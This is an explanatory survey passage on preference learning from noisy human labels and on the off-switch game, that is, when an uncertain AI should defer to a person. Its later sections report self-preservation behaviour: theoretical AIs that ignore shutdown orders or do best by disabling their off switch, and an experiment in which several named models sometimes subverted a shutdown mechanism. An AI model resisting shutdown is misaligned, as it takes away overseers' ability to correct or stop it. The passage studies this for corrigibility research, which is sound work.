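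The experiments used two datasets with some of the labels flipped, one of helpful dialogues and one of summaries of Reddit posts. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, was then trained, and GPT-5 compared its responses with those from before preference training. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the trained model's responses. rDPO is a correction from 2024 that also uses the flip rate.

| Loss | Dialogue, no added flips | 20% | 40% | Summaries, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
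|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| DPO with the flip likelihood | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

When 40% of labels are flipped, plain DPO loses about 16 percentage points on each dataset, while the flip likelihood loses 5 on dialogue and 9 on summaries. On summaries, the flip likelihood is hardly better than rDPO, but it beats plain DPO by 14 points even with no added flips. Errors in the original labels may explain some of that gap, but the flip likelihood also gives less weight to sincere labels that the model considers improbable, which may help for other reasons.

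Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, use a less demanding measure, how often a trained model ranks two responses correctly. They prove that if the model represents good and bad examples very differently and has enough data, its error stays close to zero until the flip rate η approaches 50%. This makes sense because random flips at a rate below 50% leave most labels correct. The amount of data needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 times its no-flip value at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%.

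Their tests on Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. Accuracy fell sooner on a dataset about the desire to remove safety precautions, whose examples the model separated poorly, than on one it separated well. Errors that were more common on close pairs had similar effects to random flips. Flips shrink the inferred gaps between responses before they reverse them, and the size of those gaps determines how far training moves the model. A model can therefore rank responses correctly and still write worse ones.

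### Disagreement is not always noise

Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in a popular Anthropic dataset are noise, and Wang and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 40%. We can compare these figures with flip rates inferred from how often labels agree. If every pair had a right answer and each label were flipped independently with probability η, two labels would match with probability (1 − η)² + η². People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the same reply again 68% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. In *TaP* (2025), different annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, which corresponds to about 11%. Unanimous agreement is harder to reach in larger groups. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

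But labels can also differ because people want different things, or because they have no preference and the form makes them choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't separate these explanations. Here are three groups of labellers who all split evenly between two responses.

| Labellers | Same person disagrees with herself | Two people disagree | "No preference", if offered |
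|---|---|---|---|
| All choose at random because of noise | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer one response, half the other | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| None has a preference, so each tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice identifies the second group, and a "no preference" button identifies the third. If we score the two answers as +1 and −1, the rate at which different people disagree minus the rate at which people disagree with themselves is half the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. Both rates must come from the same pairs, so we can't subtract the figures above. The annotators in *TaP* agreed with each other more often than the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with themselves, which would make the variance negative.

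The distinction matters because each group needs a different response: averaging out the noise, training separate models, or asking a better question. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a learner with only forced choices picked the right response about as often as it would by chance. With both repeats and the button, it picked the right response reliably.

Some work on reward models leaves out pairs of replies that people judge to be close in quality. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where someone had rated one reply much better, because people were so unreliable at repeating their slight preferences. Leaving out the other pairs makes the labels more consistent, but removes evidence about which replies are nearly equal. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models track human ratings less well when responses are similar in quality or annotators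 disagree about them, and suggested that training on high-agreement examples may be the reason.

Kaufmann and colleagues estimate how strong a preference is from the agreement among four annotators. Their reward model scored 3 percentage points higher on a standard benchmark than one trained with plain logit. But agreement is an imperfect measure of strength, because an even split can come from two groups with strong, opposing preferences.

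### Ties

Plain logit has no probability for a tie, so *TODO* (2024) notes that the DPO loss can't use tied pairs. One remedy is to give ties a probability of their own. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, use a formula that Davidson published in 1970. If g is the gap between two responses, then

- the better response wins with probability proportional to e^(g/2),
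- the worse one wins with probability proportional to e^(−g/2),
- a tie has probability proportional to ν, which measures how readily people call ties.

With ν = 1, two equally good responses tie a third of the time. At a gap of 2, the better response wins 67% of the time, the worse one wins 9% of the time and they tie 24% of the time. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) build a different tie model into a version of DPO, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) addresses the same problem.

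Throwing ties away wastes a lot of data. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and found that voters called a tie in 35% of comparisons between unrelated models.

Whether dropping ties also biases the learner depends on why people call them. In Davidson's formula, the odds between the two responses are e^g whether or not we count ties, so dropping them loses information but adds no bias. Dropping ties does add bias if people call a tie whenever they perceive a difference smaller than σ. At a true gap of 0.5σ, the better response then wins 31% of the time and the worse one 7%. Without the ties, the better one wins 82% of the remaining comparisons, and a probit learner infers a gap of 0.92σ, almost twice the true one.

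None of these formulas distinguishes "both are good" from "both are bad", because they depend only on the gap between the two responses' utilities. To use such answers, a learner needs the likelihood for accepting everything above a standard. If the labeller means that each response is good in a different way, the learner needs more than one utility function.

### More than two responses

Developers often start with more than two responses to a prompt. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI asked labellers to rank several responses, then split each ranking into all its pairs. In many academic studies, researchers score several responses with a reward model and keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

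Using all the pairs counts each choice several times, as with the snacks, and makes the learner overconfident.

Keeping only the top and bottom responses causes a different error if the ranking is noisy, because the learner overestimates the difference in reward between them. Suppose a labeller ranks three responses by Plackett-Luce, with weights e^r of 3, 2 and 1. In a direct comparison, she would choose the response with weight 3 over the one with weight 1 with odds of 3 to 1. She ranks all three in the correct order with probability 1/3 and in reverse order with probability 1/15, so the odds are 5 to 1 among rankings that put these two responses at opposite ends. A learner that treats those pairs as direct comparisons infers a reward difference of ln 5 ≈ 1.61 instead of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

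*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) trains on the whole choice rather than on pairs. It keeps DPO's definition of utility but replaces the pairwise likelihood with multinomial logit when the labeller picks the best response from a set, and with Plackett-Luce when she ranks her top two.

They also try a model that depends only on the order of the responses. If m responses in the set are better than y, the labeller picks y with probability

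φ^m/(1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1)),

where n is the size of the set and φ is between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, she picks the best of three 57% of the time, the middle one 29% and the worst 14%. For two responses, this is a constant error rate. The training loss uses a smooth approximation to the number of rejected responses that the model scores above the chosen one, with more weight on prompts where φ is small.

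Tang and Feng generated several responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, used a reward model to rank them, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the ranked responses. An AI judge then compared the trained model's answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks. One of these, AlpacaEval, also reports a win rate adjusted for length, because judges tend to favour long answers.

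| Likelihood and data | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO, top two cut into pairs | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Multinomial logit, best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| Multinomial logit, top two of five | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Order only, pairs | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Order only, best of five | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
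| Order only, top two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

Splitting the top-two rankings into pairs did worse on all three measures than fitting multinomial logit to the same rankings. This is the study's clearest evidence for modeling each choice as a whole. The gain from bigger sets is less certain. Moving from pairs to the best of five raised the logit model's AlpacaEval score by 8 points, but almost all of that gain disappeared after adjusting for response length. Changing the likelihood while keeping pairs helped about as much. Asking for the top three or four of five brought no clear further gain, and Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to rank reliably.

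A single reward model, rather than people, ranked the responses, so one utility function could explain every ranking. People's choices among five long responses could be much noisier.

If a labeller marks several responses as good without ranking them, one possible loss uses the total weight of the chosen responses divided by the total weight of all responses. This ratio is the probability that a single pick comes from the chosen group, so one response with a very large weight is enough to make it high. If the chosen responses have weights of 100 and 0.01 and the rejected one has a weight of 1, the ratio is 99%. The best-two likelihood is only 1%, because the model ranks one of the chosen responses below the rejected one.

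### Responses that resemble each other

Chatbot Arena's leaderboard gives each model one score, so it relies on Luce's choice axiom. If we know how often model A beats B and B beats C, the scores determine how often A beats C. Bakshi and colleagues found that this prediction fails for related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, but their results against other models imply 60.3%.

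Overall, the log-odds between two versions of a model were 1.37 times as large as the scores predict. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Noise shared by related models would explain this, since it cancels out when they are compared. If unrelated models share no noise, a factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 in nested logit. Related models also tied more often, so people either couldn't tell them apart or chose decisively between them.

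Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard's order. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that the effect could matter more for reward models, whose training data often mix pairs of responses from the same model with pairs from two different models.

Pairwise choices can't show the effect of adding a near-copy to a larger set, so the researchers also asked four AI judges to pick from three answers. When they pooled choices over all prompts, a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, as the red bus takes riders mostly from the blue one. Within a single prompt, the effect was smaller and was clear for only two judges. AI judges may not choose as people would here. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested language models on six conditions for rational choice, and independence of irrelevant alternatives was the one they satisfied least. Some models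 chose between nearly identical options by their position in the list.

### One utility for many people

Choices pooled across people can violate Luce's axiom even when each person's choices satisfy it. The usual reward model still fits one utility function to everyone's labels. If half the labellers prefer long answers by 2 units of utility and half prefer short ones by the same amount, the fitted difference between long and short answers is zero, even though every labeller has a preference.

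*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a 2023 proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues. If labellers differ in ways the learner can't see and every pair is equally common in the data, the fitted scores rank responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating another response. The fitted function isn't an average of people's utilities.

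Suppose three labellers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, two others rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its Borda count is 0.7. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most labellers prefer A. Without C, which nobody ranks first, the reward model would rank A first. *AllotNet* (2026) warns that the Borda count can also favour an option that harms a minority.

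Sometimes no single ranking can match the majority's preference on every pair of responses. If a third of people rank three responses ABC from best to worst, a third BCA and a third CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can agree with all three majorities, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, keep the pairwise preferences instead. Their method repeatedly replaces a response with another, favouring ones that people prefer to it. If the original model produced the three responses in this example equally often, the method would eventually do so too.

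*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single model serves a mixed population best by following people's average reward. It proves that standard estimation methods can't correct DPO towards this goal, even approximately, when the labels are anonymous. An approximate correction becomes possible with pairs of labels from the same person. Averaging rewards also requires deciding how to compare one person's units of utility with another's, which choices alone can't settle.

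### What a third option reveals

A learner could instead try to find out which tastes exist in the population and how common they are. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that this is impossible in general if each person makes only one choice between two responses. The proof uses two equally common groups with opposite tastes. If someone in one group picks y over z with probability L(g), someone in the other does so with probability L(−g). These two probabilities add up to 1, so the population splits 50–50 on every pair, as it would if everyone were indifferent between the two responses.

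Choices among three responses can distinguish these populations. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, and each step up in length is worth +2 units to half the people and −2 to the other half.

| Population | Long over short | Medium over short | Picks from all three: short, medium, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half like length, half dislike it | 50% | 50% | 44%, 12%, 44% |
| Nobody cares about length | 50% | 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

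Few people in the divided population pick the medium response, because it is nobody's favourite. Each person's choices follow Luce's axiom, but the pooled choices violate it, which shows that there are two groups.

The general result, which Fox and colleagues proved in 2012, says that one choice per person among three or more options determines the whole distribution of tastes, given unlimited people. Chidambaram and colleagues list its conditions:

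- Each person chooses by multinomial logit, and her utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for averages of their powers to determine the distribution. Normal and uniform distributions both qualify.
- The features vary freely over some range around zero.
- People's weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see.

The last condition would fail if people wrote their own prompts, because someone who asks for legal advice may want different things from someone who asks for jokes. Pairs are also enough if the learner can link many varied choices to the same person, but the number of choices it needs from each person grows with the number of features.

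Chidambaram and colleagues use such data to train several language models at once, one for each group of people. Their method estimates the probability that each person belongs to each group, trains each group's model with people weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. The likelihood is multinomial logit with DPO's utilities, so it can handle one chosen response and any number of rejected ones.

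The method was tested on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per simulated person. With three-way choices, the best model for each of the opposites predicted 58% of that personality's preferences, compared with 52% and 55% with pairs. For the third personality, pairs did slightly better, at 65% against 63%. Models trained with the personalities already known reached 71% to 77%, so the method recovered only part of the structure. A pick from three also carries more information than a pick from two, which may account for some of the gain.

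A developer who can release only one model still has to combine the groups' preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues do this by minimising the largest loss that any group suffers relative to having its own model. In a simulation based on opinion polls from four countries, the worst-off group lost 1.73 units of reward, compared with 3.18 under ordinary DPO.

The condition least likely to hold for real people is probably that everyone follows multinomial logit. A uniform population also violates Luce's axiom if its members see two of the three responses as near-copies or are prone to context effects. In either case, a learner that assumes logit could mistake the population for one divided into groups. Repeated choices by the same people would help distinguish these cases, because people in a divided population would keep making the same kind of choice.

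## When an AI that is unsure of a person's values should defer

Training a chatbot on labels produces one estimate of what people prefer, but an AI that acts for someone also needs to know how much to trust such an estimate. Suppose an assistant has learned from a woman's past choices that she would probably like a certain hotel. It can book the room, do nothing, or propose the booking and let her decide. The best option depends on how sure the assistant is about her utilities and how often she makes mistakes.

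### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study when an AI should defer to a person, because an AI with a reason to act without asking may also have a reason to disable its off switch. In their game, a robot aims to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching it off has a utility of 0.

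*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with a hotel-booking example from Stuart Russell, one of its inventors. Given the AI's information, the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −40 to 60 units to the customer. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If the AI asks and she never errs, she accepts with probability 60%, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is better because she turns down every booking that would have made her worse off.

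Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, waiting is never worse than the other two moves, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its plan is good or bad for her. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, but some remains as long as it has any doubt. If the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 on average and waiting is worth 40.5.

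When a robot is certain of a person's utility, deferring to her is worthwhile only if she never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge when to stop it, so the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

### Learning first, then deciding

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli and colleagues add the learning step. The AI computes a Gaussian process posterior from a record of the person's noisy choices. It then compares a new option x with the status quo o, and either implements x, keeps o or defers to her. If it defers, she chooses between x and o with the same kind of noise.

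Let g be the gain from acting, u(x) − u(o), and let the AI's posterior for g be a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation q. Compared with keeping o, acting is worth m. Deferring gives her g if she accepts, which happens with probability Φ(g/σ), so it is worth

E[g × Φ(g/σ)] = m × Φ(m/c) + (q²/c) × φ(m/c), where c = √(q² + σ²).

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

Suppose acting and doing nothing both have an expected utility of 0, and q = 1. If the person never errs, σ is 0 and deferring is worth 0.40. If her judgement of each option has noise with a variance of 1, σ is 1.41 and deferring is worth 0.23. Her mistakes remove almost half of the benefit, but deferring is still better than either option.

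Now suppose the AI is certain that acting gains 0.2, and she has the same noise. Deferring is worth 0.2 × Φ(0.2/1.41) = 0.11, which is less than the 0.2 from acting, so the AI should act. It can't learn anything from her answer, and she might turn down the better option by mistake.

Benavoli and colleagues prove a result for each combination of person and AI. The last column shows the formula's result when acting gains 0.2 on average and an error-prone person has σ = 1.41.

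| Person | AI | Result | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | Certain | Deferring ties with the best other move | 0.20 |
| Sometimes errs | Certain | Deferring is never best | 0.11 |
| Never errs | Uncertain | Deferring is always best | 0.51 if q = 1 |
| Sometimes errs | Uncertain | It depends on the numbers | 0.34 if q = 1, 0.18 if q = 0.5 |

If the person sometimes errs, the AI's uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for it to defer. In the last row, the AI should defer only if q is above about 0.59.

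A formula from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows what decides this. The advantage of deferring over the best other move is

q² × (the average rate at which her chance of accepting rises with g) − |m| × (the probability that she overrules the AI's best guess).

The first term is the benefit of her answers tracking her utility. The second is what the AI would expect to lose by deferring if her answers had nothing to do with her utility. When q = 1, the terms are 0.23 and 0.09, so deferring is better by 0.14. When q = 0.5, they are 0.07 and 0.09, so acting is better.

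These calculations assume normal posteriors and a simple noise model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic. It solves the game for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and finds that the robot's best move depends on only five statistics.

### An AI that never asked

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a random utility function and 30 noisy preferences generated from it. The AI then chose its move using one of four versions of the posterior. The simplest kept only the most probable utility function, much as an ordinary neural network does. The others used the Laplace approximation, expectation propagation (also a bell-curve approximation), or samples from the exact posterior.

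With the single estimate, the AI never deferred. This was inevitable, because a single estimate sets q to zero and the formula then rules out deferring to anyone who errs. The other three versions led to similar decisions, and sampling came closest to the best ones. Their similarity suggests that even a rough measure of uncertainty is enough to change the AI's behaviour. But the simulation results show only how often the AI made each move, not how much utility the person lost. In the example with m = 0.2 and q = 1, an AI that ignored its uncertainty would gain her 0.20 on average instead of 0.34.

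Developers could make an AI defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty, but this can make the AI less useful. Suppose acting gains 1 unit, the AI's correct q is 0.1, and σ is 1.41. Deferring is worth only 0.76 because the person sometimes makes mistakes. If developers set q to 3, the AI will defer, and the person will lose about a quarter of the gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the AI is most useful when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior. Exaggerating it does more damage when the AI has more actions to choose from.

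### The cost of asking

Questions take up the person's time. When Benavoli and colleagues subtract a penalty for each message, an AI that is certain of the person's utilities never defers, even if the person never errs. An uncertain AI should defer only if the advantage of doing so exceeds the penalty. In the example with equal expected utilities and a noisy person, it shouldn't defer if the penalty is above 0.23. They conclude that people who value their off switch shouldn't penalise an AI for sending messages.

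They make the cost proportional to |u(o)|, the size of the status quo's utility. This is odd, because adding the same number to every utility would change the cost but none of her choices. Making the cost a multiple of σ would avoid the problem.

### Options she can't compare

Sometimes a person can't tell which of two options is better because the difference in value is too small for her to notice. Benavoli and colleagues let her keep both options in that case, and they give deferring a small penalty because her answer is imprecise. An AI that is certain the difference is that small therefore shouldn't defer. If it is certain the difference is larger, deferring is as good as its best alternative, because in this model she makes no mistakes about differences she can notice.

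*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* supposes that when her utilities conflict and she still has to pick one option, she weighs her criteria against each other, with weights that vary slightly from one choice to the next. In the earlier example, the fast and light laptops are each 1.7 units ahead on one criterion. If her weight on speed averages 60% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, she picks the fast laptop about 84% of the time. A learner that assumes one utility function will treat the other 16% as errors, even though she has never picked a laptop that another one dominates. An AI that is certain of that function won't defer to her.

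Letting her say that the options are incomparable removes these apparent errors. The paper proves that deferring to an error-free person is then never dominated. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one, because acting without deferring may not be dominated either. For example, if x is faster than o but heavier, an AI that knows this can implement x without breaking any rule of the theory. The paper treats the AI as undecided in such cases. It also predicts more deferring overall, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one.

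### As the AI learns more

The game ends after one decision, whereas a real assistant would keep learning and its q would shrink. If two options have equal expected utilities and the person never errs, deferring is worth 0.4 × q. At q = 0.1 that is 0.04, so even a small penalty for asking eventually outweighs the benefit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their result assumes the person's decision is the AI's only source of information about her utility. If the AI has other sources, it may do best to disable its off switch, learn what it can, and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise says that whether an AI defers depends on where else it can get the same information, as well as on how well calibrated it is.

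Once the AI has learned everything it can from people, uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to obey them. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. One reply is that by then the AI knows what people want, so little is lost if it stops asking. This is a good reply if the AI's prior and its model of human error are right, but if they are wrong, the AI can become certain of the wrong values even with unlimited data.

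Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is sure that people want paperclips and unsure only about the colour, so it has a reason to ask about the colour but not about the plan.

### If the prior or the error model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a wrong model. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign in the AI's reward function, so the AI calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person says, even if she tells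 it to shut down. The loss of 50 happens 5% of the time and lowers the average outcome by 2.5, which is more than the AI can gain in the other cases.

The faulty AI is uncertain, and the person knows something it doesn't. But neither of the values it considers possible would give it a reason to stop.

Carey considers several repairs. If programmers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown instructions, the person can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. This fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which the shutdown switch works. Another proposal has the AI follow orders for a trial period, then act independently only if its model predicted those orders well. But if a software error makes the AI treat a good action and a bad one as the same action, it will predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial and always perform the bad action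 afterwards.

Carey argues that an off switch shouldn't depend on a flawless prior and reward function, because it is meant for cases where programmers have made mistakes. This is his answer to the objection that any safety method fails if programmers implement it wrongly. He recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers could verify, and an AI with no incentive to remove it.

Smaller modelling mistakes can also stop an AI from deferring. Using the plain product of pairwise probabilities can make one pick from ten options count as about five picks. With plenty of data, this would shrink a correct q of 1 to about 0.45. If acting gains 0.2 on average and σ is 1.41, the AI will then act, although deferring is worth 0.34. Overestimating the person's rationality makes the AI rely too much on her answer, which favours deferring, but also makes it too sure of what it inferred from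 her past mistakes, which favours acting.

The AI may also misunderstand her answer, as Neth points out. When the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, asking is only 0.5 units better than booking outright. If the AI mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, 2% of the time whatever the hotel is worth, asking is worth 39.7, less than the 40 from booking outright. If 2% of her answers are instead wrong because of probit noise, with σ = 2.5, nearly all the mistakes involve bookings that make little difference to her, and asking is still worth about 40.5.

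Even a person who never errs can lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* studies AIs that know things the person doesn't and finds that an AI helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* acknowledges that differing beliefs undermine its guarantees and leaves the problem to future work.

Neth also questions whether an AI would always value the person's answer. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcome, and an AI that follows one may avoid potentially misleading information. An AI may also doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly, since exact Bayesian updating is often too hard to compute. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* replies that approximate updating is still better than ignoring uncertainty, as it was in the simulations. That supports using approximations, but it doesn't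 restore the guarantee. Neth argues that any chance of updating wrongly creates some situations in which refusing information is better.

### Acting without asking and resisting shutdown

Benavoli and colleagues interpret an AI that doesn't defer as one that disables its off switch. They assume that the AI will propose an improvement whenever it can, so if it doesn't defer, it will act. This interpretation is too broad, because an assistant that books a hotel without asking may still stop when told to, and one that does nothing hasn't resisted anyone. The formula shows when a question is worth asking, but whether the AI will accept an interruption it didn't ask for is a separate decision with its own payoffs.

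### Systems trained on one reward estimate

The usual reward model gives each response a single score, so it has no q. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* concludes that developers must abandon single-score predictions if they want AIs that defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why this gap is easy to overlook. An AI behaves the same whether it uses the full range of possible rewards or just their average, unless it can still learn about its reward function from someone's corrections.

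However, the theorem doesn't imply that a chatbot trained this way will never ask. It applies to an AI that calculates the expected utility of each move, including the value of the person's answer. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture behind current language models obviously corresponds to such a calculation. A question is also a response that labellers can choose or reject. If they prefer "Shall I book it?" to a booking nobody requested, ordinary training will make the question more likely, even if the model never estimates its uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* describes a similar argument by Christiano, that rewarding deference in training could plausibly make it a stable trait. But the model would then ask in situations like those where labellers liked questions, which may not be the ones where it knows least about a particular user.

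*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models tested resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, than when it was in the user's message. The off-switch game doesn't predict that difference, and the experiment doesn't show that the models resisted because they lacked an estimate of uncertainty.

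Developers could instead make deference a fixed priority that doesn't depend on uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* proposes a two-layer utility in which the AI uses task utility only to choose between options that comply equally well with the person's shutdown instruction, so no amount of task utility can outweigh compliance. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also ranks deference, keeping the shutdown switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding large side effects above the task.

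Such priorities are hard to learn from choices. If the data don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown each time, the learner will infer a general preference for or against shutdown, depending on which was more common. An AI with such a preference would try to cause or prevent its own shutdown accordingly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* therefore recommends building in the shutdown layer and learning only the task utility from people's choices.
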